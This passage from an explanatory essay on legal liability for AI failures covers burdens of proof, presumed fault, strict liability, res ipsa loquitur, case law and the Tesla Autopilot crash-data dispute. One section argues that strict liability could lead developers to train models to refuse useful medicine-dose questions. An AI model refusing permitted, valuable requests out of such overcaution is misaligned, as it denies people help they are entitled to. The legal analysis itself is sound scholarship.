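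Rare AI failures are unlikely to meet those assumptions, because the evidence is often inconclusive. In *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022) changed the model to allow for cases in which the party with the burden cannot establish what happened, and found that the burden then does affect care. When claimants have trouble proving their case, presuming negligence strengthens the incentive to be careful, and presuming no negligence weakens it. The claimant's 30 percent success rate has the same effect in the AI example.

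Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, a party has the strongest incentive to take care when the other party bears the burden of proof in a dispute over its behaviour. He notes that the law usually works this way, since claimants must prove the defendant's negligence and defendants must prove the claimant's. Hay and Spier's model suggests that a reversed burden could backfire because only careful developers would spend money proving they were careful. But that cost is small in the AI example. A careful developer would have to spend at least $18 million defending each case before the presumption stopped working, whereas leaving the burden on the claimant lets careless developers escape 70 percent of the time.

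### Presumed fault and strict liability suit different accidents

*Burden of Proof and Strict Liability* (Gómez, 2001) argues that presumed fault and strict liability suit different kinds of accident, although lawyers sometimes treat the first as a mild form of the second. Gómez divides the probability of an accident when the defendant was careless by the probability of one when the defendant was careful. A high ratio means that an accident is good evidence of carelessness, which favours presuming fault. A ratio close to one means that accidents are nearly as common among careful people as among careless ones. Presuming fault would then make many careful people prove they had taken care, while ordinary negligence would give them no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm that remains despite their care, so they will limit the activity if it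 isn't worth the harm.

The ratio is five in the AI example. It might be much higher for a wrong drug dose that basic testing would have caught. For a failure that no known test can detect, it could be close to one, and Gómez's argument would then favour strict liability. His one exception is that presuming fault may still be sensible for a dangerous activity if evidence costs the victim far more than the injurer. AI claimants often face this difference in costs, so the choice between presumed fault and strict liability is closer for AI than for most of the activities he had in mind.

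Gómez also identified a case in which reversing the burden of proof weakens the incentive to take care. Some courts deduct the harm that would have happened even with due care, so a careless developer in the example would pay only $80,000. A precaution that cost $79,000 would then save the developer $1,000. But a careful developer who bears the burden also has a 0.2 percent chance of paying for a defence. If that defence cost more than $500,000, its expected cost would exceed the $1,000 saving, and skipping the precaution would be cheaper. The effect therefore matters mainly for precautions that are barely worth their cost.

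*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) applies this kind of analysis to AI in the European Union. It argues that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, which may justify giving producers more of the responsibility. A rebuttable presumption can reduce the information gap between victim and wrongdoer. Strict liability can be justified where the source of danger is unpredictable, as animals and children are, and someone can supervise it. AI developers often know more than victims but still can't predict their systems, so both arguments apply to them.

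### When courts get it wrong

In the example, a careful developer facing a presumption of fault still loses one case in five. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence against a defendant should be to make society as well off as possible. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful behaviour, but it also discourages useful activities that a court might wrongly punish. Kaplow finds that the best requirement depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind the "more likely than not" standard.

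In the AI example, if 90 percent of developers take the precaution, there is only a 36 percent chance that a developer whose system caused an accident was careless. Under the ordinary standard of proof, a court with no other evidence would find for the developer every time. Each verdict would be more likely right than wrong, but developers would have no reason to take the precaution.

Courts can also mistakenly hold careful developers liable, which can keep good systems off the market. Under the presumption, a developer that expects to earn $60,000 from a release would go ahead if courts cleared careful developers 80 percent of the time, because care would cost it $54,000. If courts cleared them only 20 percent of the time, care would cost $66,000 and the developer would cancel the release. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* models how harmless acts are discouraged in this way, and treats the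 burden as one policy tool alongside enforcement effort and the size of penalties.

*A theory of legal presumptions* (2000), by Bernardo, Talley and Welch, describes a similar trade-off. Strong presumptions in favour of defendants end lawsuits but encourage defendants to neglect precautions. Strong presumptions in favour of claimants do the reverse, and moderate ones leave some neglect and some lawsuits. Parties may also distort the evidence, but *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the ordinary standard of proof can still produce the right amount of care if courts exclude certain kinds of evidence. The same rules can also lead to a bad outcome, which telling courts who has the burden helps to avoid.

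### Whether to keep records

The records a developer keeps partly determine how often courts err. Suppose it costs the developer $5,000 to keep logs of how it trained, tested and monitored its system.

If the law presumes fault, a careful developer has a good reason to pay for logs. Without them, it might rebut the presumption only 20 percent of the time and expect to pay $16,000 in damages. With them, it rebuts the presumption 80 percent of the time, as in the table, and expects to pay $4,000. The logs save $12,000 in damages, or $7,000 after their cost. A careless developer has no such reason, because its logs would reveal the missing precaution. Courts could therefore treat the absence of logs as a sign of carelessness.

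The incentive reverses when the claimant has the burden of proof. If logs raise the claimant's chance of proving carelessness from 30 to 80 percent, they cost a careless developer another $50,000 in expected damages. They don't help a careful developer, because claimants cannot win against it. Even if courts wrongly found against careful developers in one case out of ten, those errors would cost each one only $2,000, which is less than the logs cost. A developer therefore spends least by keeping no logs and skipping the precaution.

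A law requiring logs would change this without moving the burden of proof. The careless developer would then expect to pay $80,000 in damages, so it would take the $50,000 precaution. This assumes that claimants can obtain the logs and that developers don't falsify them.

Under strict liability, only logs that bear on causation affect whether the developer is liable. Suppose claimants can link the harm to the AI system 60 percent of the time without logs and 90 percent of the time with them. Keeping logs would then raise a careless developer's expected damages from $60,000 to $90,000. Without logs, the precaution reduces expected damages by only $48,000, which is less than it costs. Strict liability therefore fails to give the developer a financial reason to take the precaution if the developer can keep causation in doubt.

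Developers do have other reasons to keep logs, such as fixing faults and disproving false claims. Presumed fault would add another, much as it gives drivers in Italy a clear reason to buy a camera. Guerra and colleagues describe an Italian rule that presumes both drivers in a collision are equally at fault. If only one can prove that they drove carefully, the other bears the whole loss. Guerra and colleagues also point out that helmet cameras, black boxes and location tracking have made it easier to rebut a presumption of fault.

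### Whether to look for danger

A developer can also avoid creating evidence against itself by not investigating risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that tests its product and discloses the risks may later cite this as proof of reasonable care. But the same documents may help claimants prove causation, and proof that the company knew of the danger can expose it to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Market pressure also discourages companies from looking for problems. Regulators can at least demand tests and reports from makers of other dangerous products, but Ramakrishnan saw no comparable regime for AI developers.

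Strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because evidence that the developer behaved badly would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the developer, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful.

His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy. Logs may reveal a cyberattack that a criminal carries out through the developer's own service, but if the criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never find out which model was involved. The difficulty of proving causation therefore favours publishing the weights, the riskier choice, under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, however, the developer must also consider that a jury may find publishing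 careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

That argument is sound only if publishing the weights reduces victims' chance of proving causation by a larger factor than it increases the expected harm. If publication doubled the expected harm, a strictly liable developer would pay more if the chance of proof fell by a quarter, but half as much if it fell by three quarters.

Strict liability also gives claimants less reason to find out and publicise how a developer manages risk. Ramakrishnan takes this seriously, but he thinks it may be wrong to make injured people bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He expects many claimants to investigate anyway, since proof of egregious conduct can increase their damages.

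Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses two alternatives for AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The first would give developers immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. The second, a no-fault scheme, would compensate victims quickly without asking who was to blame. Immunity would make it safer for a developer to write down what it finds. But the developer in the example would save $50,000 by skipping the precaution, unless the auditors checked for it.

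### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers of advanced AI should face strict liability. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil points to failures that "arise not from inadequate precautions but from emergent behaviors" that science cannot yet predict or prevent. No court can name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken against such a failure, so Weil believes negligence law cannot deal with it. In negligence cases, courts also consider how carefully the developer acted, but usually not whether it should have released the system at all.

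Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks a jury would react badly to. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

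His reply is persuasive for a system that remains very dangerous despite its developer's precautions. It is less persuasive for an assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 10 million sessions and is useful in most of the others. A jury could reasonably decide that the developer was right to release it, and people harmed by that advice would receive nothing. Weil is right that negligence leaves a gap there, although people may disagree about whether the developer should compensate them.

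They also disagree about causation, that is, whether a test the developer carelessly failed to run would have prevented this particular failure. Weil thinks the opacity of AI will often make this hard to establish.

In the earlier example, the precaution would prevent 80 percent of a careless developer's accidents, so a claimant could show that it would probably have prevented theirs. But suppose the precaution reduced the probability of harm only from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. It would then prevent 40 percent of accidents, and every claimant would fail to meet the "more likely than not" standard, even with clear proof that the developer was careless. The developer would pay no damages for omitting a precaution that prevents $40,000 of expected harm.

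Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This would help in the 40 percent case, but a claimant would be relying on the court's leniency, whereas strict liability doesn't require proof that negligence caused the harm.

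Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it can prevent worthwhile releases when the developer cannot charge for all the benefits. The careful developer in the earlier example, which expects to earn $60,000 from a release, would face costs of $70,000 under strict liability and cancel. That would be the right decision if nobody else benefited. But if the release were worth another $30,000 to the public, strict liability would prevent a release worth $20,000 more than it cost.

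In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, the economist Steven Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies. A $30,000 subsidy would make the release worthwhile, and the developer would still pay for all the harm. Weil, too, would direct grants, tax credits or prizes to forms of AI development that benefit other people.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could estimate the right amounts for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers particular questions. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $2 to the average user, earns the developer one cent, and causes five cents of expected harm. A strictly liable developer expects to lose four cents per answer, so it will train the model to refuse. A large grant for building the model would not change that. Only a subsidy for this kind of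 answer would help, and legislators are unlikely to set one for every kind of question. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

That is the strongest part of Ramakrishnan's case, but it depends on courts being able to recognise a justified answer. He acknowledges that mistakes and legal costs may make developers too cautious under negligence too, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early.

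A narrower rule could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw, since skill at finding flaws in code helps both attackers and defenders. He is more open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, such as encouraging a psychotic user's delusions, because they already strongly suggest carelessness. But he prefers a malfunction rule within negligence law.

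### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that can't. It has $5 billion in assets, could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety regimes. His figures imply the following costs.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost if negligence law requires the advanced regime |
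|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime because it can lose no more than $5 billion. Negligence gives it a better incentive, because the advanced regime protects it from all liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that strict liability gives worse incentives when a firm might go bankrupt. Presumed fault falls in between, since with the rebuttal rates used earlier, the two regimes would each cost the developer $55 million.

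But none of these rules leads to the comprehensive regime, which is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence would give developers a significant incentive to adopt it, but the figures don't support that if the developer considers only expected costs. With no precautions, it expects to lose $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to escape liability. If courts insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, so a more demanding standard of care would produce less safety.

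Weil combines strict liability with punitive damages, which could in principle help with this problem. A court could award extra damages for a small accident that revealed a much larger danger. Under the basic regime, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion. If the same weakness had a 50 percent chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $4 billion for that accident would make the developer face the full $2 billion in expectation, and it could afford to pay. If the chance were only 10 percent, the award would have to be $20 billion, four times the developer's assets. Punitive damages therefore work poorly when a minor accident is unlikely to come first. And if courts award them only against developers that knew of the danger, a developer that investigates and finds one exposes itself to higher damages.

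Compulsory insurance is another possibility. An insurer that charged for the full expected harm would charge $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer would save money by spending the extra $190 million on safety. The insurer would need to know which regime the developer had adopted, so it would have reason to demand test results and logs. It would also need to be able to pay a $200 billion claim.

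Ramakrishnan thinks the risks of general-purpose models will be hard to insure because nobody can foresee every way people might misuse or modify them. He compares this with *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which California's highest court refused to hold manufacturers liable for other companies' dangerous parts, partly because it doubted the manufacturers could insure against unknowable risks. Buiten and colleagues note that strict liability laws sometimes require insurance and generally limit the damages a victim can claim. A limit may make the risk insurable, but a $5 billion limit would weaken the developer's incentive in the same way as having only $5 billion in assets.

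For dangers of this size, a regulator could require the comprehensive regime before release. Ramakrishnan concludes that such regulation is urgently needed, with government institutions or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. The regulator would not have to wait for an accident or worry about whether the developer could pay for the damage. But it would have to know that the comprehensive regime exists and how well it works, and developers would have to supply much of that information.

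## How courts infer fault from an unexplained accident

Someone hurt by an AI system may not know how the developer trained or tested it, but they can usually describe the accident. In some cases, courts have long accepted such a description as enough to infer fault, under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

### A barrel, a dock and an operating theatre

Nearly all commentators trace the use of "res ipsa loquitur" ("the thing speaks for itself") in negligence law to an English case of 1863, according to *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), a history of that case. A barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool merchant's upstairs storeroom and seriously injured a pedestrian named Byrne. The trial judge ended the case because Byrne had no evidence of negligence, but the jury put his damages at £50 in case a higher court disagreed. The Court of Exchequer did disagree,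 in *Byrne v. Boadle*. Chief Baron Pollock asked how someone in Byrne's position could "possibly ascertain from what cause it occurred". People who keep barrels in a warehouse have a duty to stop them rolling out, so Pollock treated the fall itself as evidence of negligence.

Two years later, *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company* concerned a man who was hit by falling bags of sugar outside a warehouse. The company argued that a jury has nothing to decide if the facts are as consistent with care as with negligence. Chief Justice Erle set out a test that courts still repeat. The defendant must have been managing the thing that caused the accident, and the accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen when people take proper care. If the defendant offers no explanation, the accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness.

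In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California extended the rule to a group of possible wrongdoers. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a pain in his right arm and shoulder, which grew worse until he could not lift the arm. His medical experts thought pressure had probably caused the paralysis. But he had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses was responsible, and the trial court dismissed his claim against all of them. The supreme court reversed, holding that everyone who had charge of him during the operation had to answer the inference of negligence with an explanation.

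No explanation for the injury emerged at the second trial. The staff who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused it, and the judge found against every defendant. The appeal court upheld that result in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949). Ybarra received compensation, but some of the defendants who had to pay had probably done nothing wrong.

### Control, or the usual culprit

Before inferring fault, American courts traditionally required that whatever caused the injury was under the defendant's "exclusive control". The torts scholar William Prosser called this wording "misleading and pernicious" (quoted in Casey, 2019, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*). When a new car's axle snaps, for example, the driver is in control of the car, but the company that supplied it is more likely to be at fault.

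The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Ramakrishnan associates the exclusive-control test with section 328D of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), but the section's wording is looser. The evidence must have "sufficiently eliminated" other responsible causes, and exclusive control is one way to show that. Section 17 of the Third Restatement (2010) drops control. Its test is whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because "a class of actors" that includes the defendant was negligent.

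Suppose an online pharmacy's AI assistant recommends a lethal dose. The developer trained the model, the pharmacy wrote its instructions, and the customer typed the question, so nobody had exclusive control. Under section 328D, the customer would need evidence that neither the pharmacy's instructions nor the question was to blame. Under section 17, the court would ask whether such advice usually results from carelessness by developers. Ramakrishnan prefers section 17 because who controlled a model is a poor guide to whether its developer was negligent. Judges in 1863 knew from ordinary life how barrels behave in a well-run warehouse, but judges today have no comparable experience of how often a carefully trained model recommends a lethal dose.

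### Permission to infer, or a shifted burden

Lawyers have disagreed since *Byrne* about whether the inference only allows a jury to find negligence or requires the defendant to disprove it. Pollock called the accident "primâ facie" evidence, meaning that it was enough for a jury to find negligence unless the merchant rebutted it. The printed summary of *Byrne v. Boadle* goes further and puts the "onus" on the merchant to prove that he had not been negligent. *The Law of Falling Objects* quotes a scholar who complained in 1929 that some courts, "perhaps unguardedly", held that the burden of proof shifted to the defendant.

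According to Casey, most American states allow but do not require juries to infer negligence, while a few create a rebuttable presumption of it. Under the majority rule, a jury may still find for the developer of the pharmacy's assistant even if the developer offers no evidence. Under a presumption that shifts the burden of production, a developer that offers no evidence loses on breach. If the burden of persuasion shifts as well, the developer also loses when the jurors find the two sides equally convincing.

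A developer with good records has reason to produce them under any of these rules. If the burden of persuasion has shifted, a developer with damaging records has to disclose them or lose. If the jury is only permitted to infer fault, that developer may prefer to say nothing and hope the jury isn't persuaded.

### When an accident is evidence of carelessness

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows when the inference is sound:

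odds of carelessness after the accident = odds before × (chance of the accident if careless ÷ chance if careful)

Suppose 20 percent of developers are careless, so the odds that a given developer is careless are 1 to 4. If the accident is five times as likely when the developer is careless, the odds after an accident become 5 to 4, or a probability of about 56 percent, and the claimant narrowly meets the "more likely than not" standard. If the accident is only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 4, or 33 percent, and the claimant doesn't meet the standard.

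| Share of developers who are careless | Accident twice as likely if careless | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

The calculation doesn't depend on how rare the accident is. If a failure occurs in five of every 10 million sessions under careless developers and one in 10 million under careful ones, the ratio is five. The ratio is also five if the rates are five in a hundred and one in a hundred. The fact that careful developers hardly ever have such accidents therefore doesn't show that this developer was probably careless, because careless developers may hardly ever have them either.

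In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority*, an English case from 1998, a 48-year-old man had a spinal anaesthetic for ankle surgery and developed serious nerve damage that nobody could fully explain. His claim failed. Such damage is rare after a careful injection, but its rarity alone doesn't mean that it is much more likely after a careless one.

Erle's words "in the absence of explanation" also make sense in these terms, because a failure to explain is also evidence. Suppose careless developers fail to produce convincing test records 80 percent of the time and careful ones 20 percent of the time. That failure is then four times as likely from a careless developer. If an accident that is only twice as likely under carelessness has already brought the probability of carelessness to 33 percent, the failure to produce records raises it to 67 percent.

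The developer's logs could provide much stronger evidence than a single accident. Suppose careful developers' assistants fail twice a day on average and careless developers' ten times a day, with the failures occurring independently. One victim's transcript would still be five times as likely if the developer was careless, but a log with ten failures in one day would be about 3,300 times as likely. If the probability of carelessness was 20 percent beforehand, that log would raise it to 99.9 percent, and a log with only two failures would lower it to 0.2 percent. A court could therefore use daily totals to clear careful developers as well as to identify careless ones, but it would need to know how often careful developers' systems fail, which would take comparable records from several companies.

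### From exploding bottles to malfunctioning products

The inference also helped create modern product liability. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress who was moving it from its case to a refrigerator. She could not say whether the bottler had put too much gas in the bottle or used flawed glass. The bottler no longer controlled the bottle when it exploded, but the Supreme Court of California held that the inference could still apply if the bottler had controlled it when the negligence probably happened and nobody had damaged it since. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Escola.

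Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to abandon negligence as the basis for liability. The bottler had offered evidence of careful inspection, but the jury had been free to disregard it. Traynor thought it "needlessly circuitous" to base liability on negligence if a careful company could still lose. He argued that manufacturers are better able than customers to prevent defects, and that they can insure against injuries and spread the cost through their prices. An injured customer also has little chance of refuting a manufacturer's account of its own factory. The same court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, in an opinion by Traynor.

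Strict liability removed the need to prove negligence, but the claimant still had to prove a defect, which can be just as hard if the product has burned or shattered. Courts responded with the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the Third Restatement on product liability (1998) allows a court to infer a defect, without proof of what the specific defect was, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale.

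*A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) explains that courts differ over how thoroughly a claimant must rule out other possible causes of an accident. In *Lindsay v. McDonnell Douglas* (1972), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a fatal air crash even though an accident report listed three possible causes, including the pilot's disorientation. By contrast, in 2006 the same court rejected a claim over a lighter that had caught fire in a man's pocket, because he had not ruled out wear and tear or misuse. Connecticut's highest court takes a middle course and weighs evidence such as the product's age, its history and similar malfunctions in similar products. Some courts have been most willing to infer a defect when the product was nearly new, such as a six-day-old car or a five-week-old chair.

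An AI model doesn't wear out, so its age should matter less. But developers update models, deployers add instructions, and users word their requests in many ways, and a developer could point to any of these as another possible cause. A claimant could answer much of this with a log of the conversation and an unchanged copy of the system that produced it. Without that evidence, the stricter courts would probably treat AI claims as they treated the claim over the lighter.

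### A surgical robot that stopped working

Beglinger's main example of the doctrine failing is *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, decided in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in 2009. Roland Mracek's surgeon planned to operate on his prostate cancer with a da Vinci surgical robot. Partway through the operation, the robot displayed error messages. The team restarted it several times and the manufacturer's representative came to help, but it still did not work properly. After a delay of about 45 minutes, the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. Mracek was left with erectile dysfunction and daily pain.

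Mracek thought that repeated error messages made the defect obvious. The judge disagreed, comparing two earlier cases. Jurors could see for themselves that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades lacked a guard, but they needed an expert to judge whether a bread truck's bumper was badly designed. The robot was more complex than the bumper, and Mracek had no expert report. The judge also accepted the manufacturer's argument that there were many other possible causes in such a complicated operation, and held that Mracek had not ruled them out.

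Beglinger proposes making such cases easier for plaintiffs to win. If a surgical robot malfunctioned and nobody had misused it, courts would presume that a defect was the cause unless the manufacturer identified another one. A manufacturer could no longer win just by pointing out that surgery is complicated.

Beglinger's presumption probably would not have helped Mracek. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against him mainly because nothing in the record linked the malfunction to his injuries. His surgeon had recommended the robot to reduce the risk of erectile dysfunction, so the condition was a known risk even if the operation went well. The presumption concerns the cause of the malfunction, and the claimant must still prove that the malfunction caused the harm.

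### If every copy has the flaw

A bottle that explodes differs from the bottler's other bottles, and that difference suggests something went wrong. But every copy of an AI model has the same trained parameters. Ramakrishnan accepts that a dangerous answer is therefore unlikely to count as a manufacturing defect, which usually means a flaw in one item. It would have to count as a design defect, meaning a flaw in the whole product line.

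Courts can also infer design defects. One test for them, the consumer-expectations test, asks whether a product was as safe as ordinary users expect. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that most cases in which courts apply this test closely resemble *res ipsa loquitur*. A design flaw in an AI model is in one respect easier to investigate than a flaw in an exploded bottle, because the bottle is gone, while an expert with access to another copy of the model can test it. Other users' conversations are also evidence about the same flaw.

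California also makes design defects easier to prove. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a loader on sloping ground when it began to tip, and falling timber hit him after he jumped clear. The Supreme Court of California held that a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court shifted the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production because manufacturers have most of the evidence about what a safer design would have involved. Few other states have gone as far in shifting the burden to manufacturers.

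The *Barker* rule would matter a great deal for opaque systems. Suppose neither side can show whether a different training method would have reduced the danger without making the assistant much less useful. The claimant would lose if required to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but would win under *Barker* if they could link the design to the harm. Developers would therefore have a reason to test alternatives before release and record why they rejected them. A developer that made a sensible choice but kept no such records could also be liable.

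### Whether logs make the inference easier

Casey thinks existing law can deal with accidents caused by robots, because the robots' records will often show who was at fault. A self-driving car's sensors record the moments before a crash in detail. Investigators can compare that record with how a safe car should have behaved without searching millions of lines of code, much as Pollock did not need to know what had happened inside the warehouse.

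California requires companies to report crashes of the self-driving cars they test. Casey counts at least 120 reports from 2014 to September 2018, and the car was driving itself in 86 of them. The authorities assigned blame in every case without examining the software, and blamed the automated system in only two of the 86. No court formally applied *res ipsa loquitur* in these cases, but Casey argues that investigators used the same reasoning by presuming that the car was at fault if no human had been negligent.

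These figures show that logs can settle ordinary traffic accidents, but the figures are much weaker evidence about unexplained AI failures because many of the crashes were simple. In two of Casey's examples, a human driver rear-ended a self-driving car that was waiting at a traffic light or edging forward from a stop sign. A log of the pharmacy customer's conversation would show that the assistant recommended a lethal dose, but not whether the developer had tested it on questions about medicines.

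Casey also describes how a partial record can mislead. After Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company quickly released a dark, low-quality video. The local police chief concluded from it that the woman had stepped out of the shadows and that no human could have reacted in time. But the car also had radar and laser sensors, which can detect people in complete darkness, so the comparison with a human driver was wrong. A company that can choose which records to release can influence what others infer from them.

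Casey would let a claimant's case proceed when the cause of an accident remains unknown, unless the evidence shows that the claimant alone was to blame. The manufacturer could then produce evidence to clear itself. He expects manufacturers to keep careful records anyway, because most of those records will show that someone else was at fault. That is plausible for cars, which share the road with careless drivers. It is less plausible for an AI assistant, because the most important records are about the developer's own testing.

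### Judging the model as if it were a person

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction doctrine" for AI models. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, and courts could adopt either or both. The first covers humanlike behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that breaches a clear or concrete safety expectation held by users or other people. A model that urged someone to kill himself, or that confirmed a deluded user's belief that his family was plotting to murder him, would meet both definitions.

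A claimant who proved a malfunction would satisfy the burden of production on breach and could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. The European Union's new product liability rules contain a related presumption for obvious malfunctions.

The rule is meant partly to spare claimants the search for an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Some of these experts probably still own shares in their old employers, and their organisations rely on the companies to grant access to models voluntarily. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Even claimants who obtain the internal documents they need may therefore find nobody willing to explain them to a jury.

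The first definition is easy for a court to apply, but it measures how bad the behaviour was, whereas negligence depends on whether reasonable care would have prevented it. Very bad behaviour is often preventable. Basic testing should reveal a model that readily encourages suicide, so a careful developer is much less likely to release one than a careless developer, and the ratio in Bayes' rule is high. Severity is weaker evidence of negligence if a user spends days devising prompts to get round the model's safeguards, because a careful developer's model might have produced an equally terrible answer.

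The second definition covers more of the rare, hard-to-explain failures. People expect a pharmacy's AI assistant not to recommend a lethal dose, so the customer's case would reach the jury. But if assistants from careless developers make this mistake only twice as often as those from careful developers, the malfunction alone implies a 33 percent chance that the developer was careless. A jury shocked by the outcome might find against the developer anyway. The definition would be more reliable if courts applied it only to dangers that known tests can detect, although claimants would then have to show that such tests exist.

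A single error by a medical AI may prove little about fault. Two systems that each detect 99 percent of cancers will probably miss cancers in different patients. If one misses a tumour that the other would have found, that doesn't show that its developer was careless, since the other system will miss a tumour that the first would have found. A fair comparison would use the systems' overall error rates, which no one can calculate from one patient's records.

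### When several companies share control

A claimant must connect the negligence to the defendant. Prosser warned that it is never enough to prove that somebody was negligent. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the developer's carelessness caused the pharmacy assistant's mistake, a 30 percent chance that the pharmacy's did, and a 30 percent chance that nobody was careless. Someone was probably negligent, but a customer who sued each company separately would fail to meet the ordinary standard of proof against either.

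Following *Ybarra*, a court could require both the developer and the pharmacy to explain their conduct. That would work best if both have useful records, such as the developer's test results and the pharmacy's instructions to the assistant. But the pharmacy may understand the model no better than its customers do. It would then have no explanation to give and might have to pay for the developer's mistake. Deployers facing this risk would have a reason to demand access to logs and a promise of compensation before agreeing to use a model.

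Courts might not extend *Ybarra* so far. The doctors and nurses were a small group looking after an unconscious man, whereas an AI developer may never deal with the customer. Unlike that patient, the customer also takes part in the conversation, so the companies could argue that misuse was to blame. A complete transcript could rebut that argument by showing that the customer asked an ordinary question, but it would not establish which company was careless.

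### How much depends on the judge

English medical cases suggest that claimants could not rely on courts to infer fault from an unexplained accident. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man was treated in hospital for two stiff fingers and left with four, and Lord Justice Denning expected the hospital to explain why. Later judges became reluctant to make this inference because they thought that better record-keeping had made it unnecessary and that operations often go wrong without negligence. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court treated the rule allowing the inference as expired and told judges to weigh circumstantial evidence in the ordinary way.

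English courts have since used much the same reasoning without calling it res ipsa loquitur. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a patient suffered a bile duct injury well away from where the surgeon had been working, during an apparently uncomplicated operation to remove her gallbladder. The Court of Appeal held that the injury called for an explanation, but said its approach had "nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur".

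This flexibility lets a judge help a claimant who has no other way to prove a strong case. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, and judges may reserve the inference for the most shocking failures. Developers would then have little reason to expect to be held liable for a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

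## AI failures in court and under investigation

In the best-known recent disputes over AI, the claimants had or eventually obtained records of what the system did, so they did not have to ask a court to infer fault from an unexplained accident. The parties argued instead about what the company knew and could have prevented.

### The crash data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon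 Angulo, was severely injured.

The car immediately sent Tesla a "snapshot", a package of data showing what its cameras and sensors had detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla's system confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. When Angulo and Benavides Leon's family asked for the data in 2023 as part of their lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find a snapshot and had concluded that the car never sent one.

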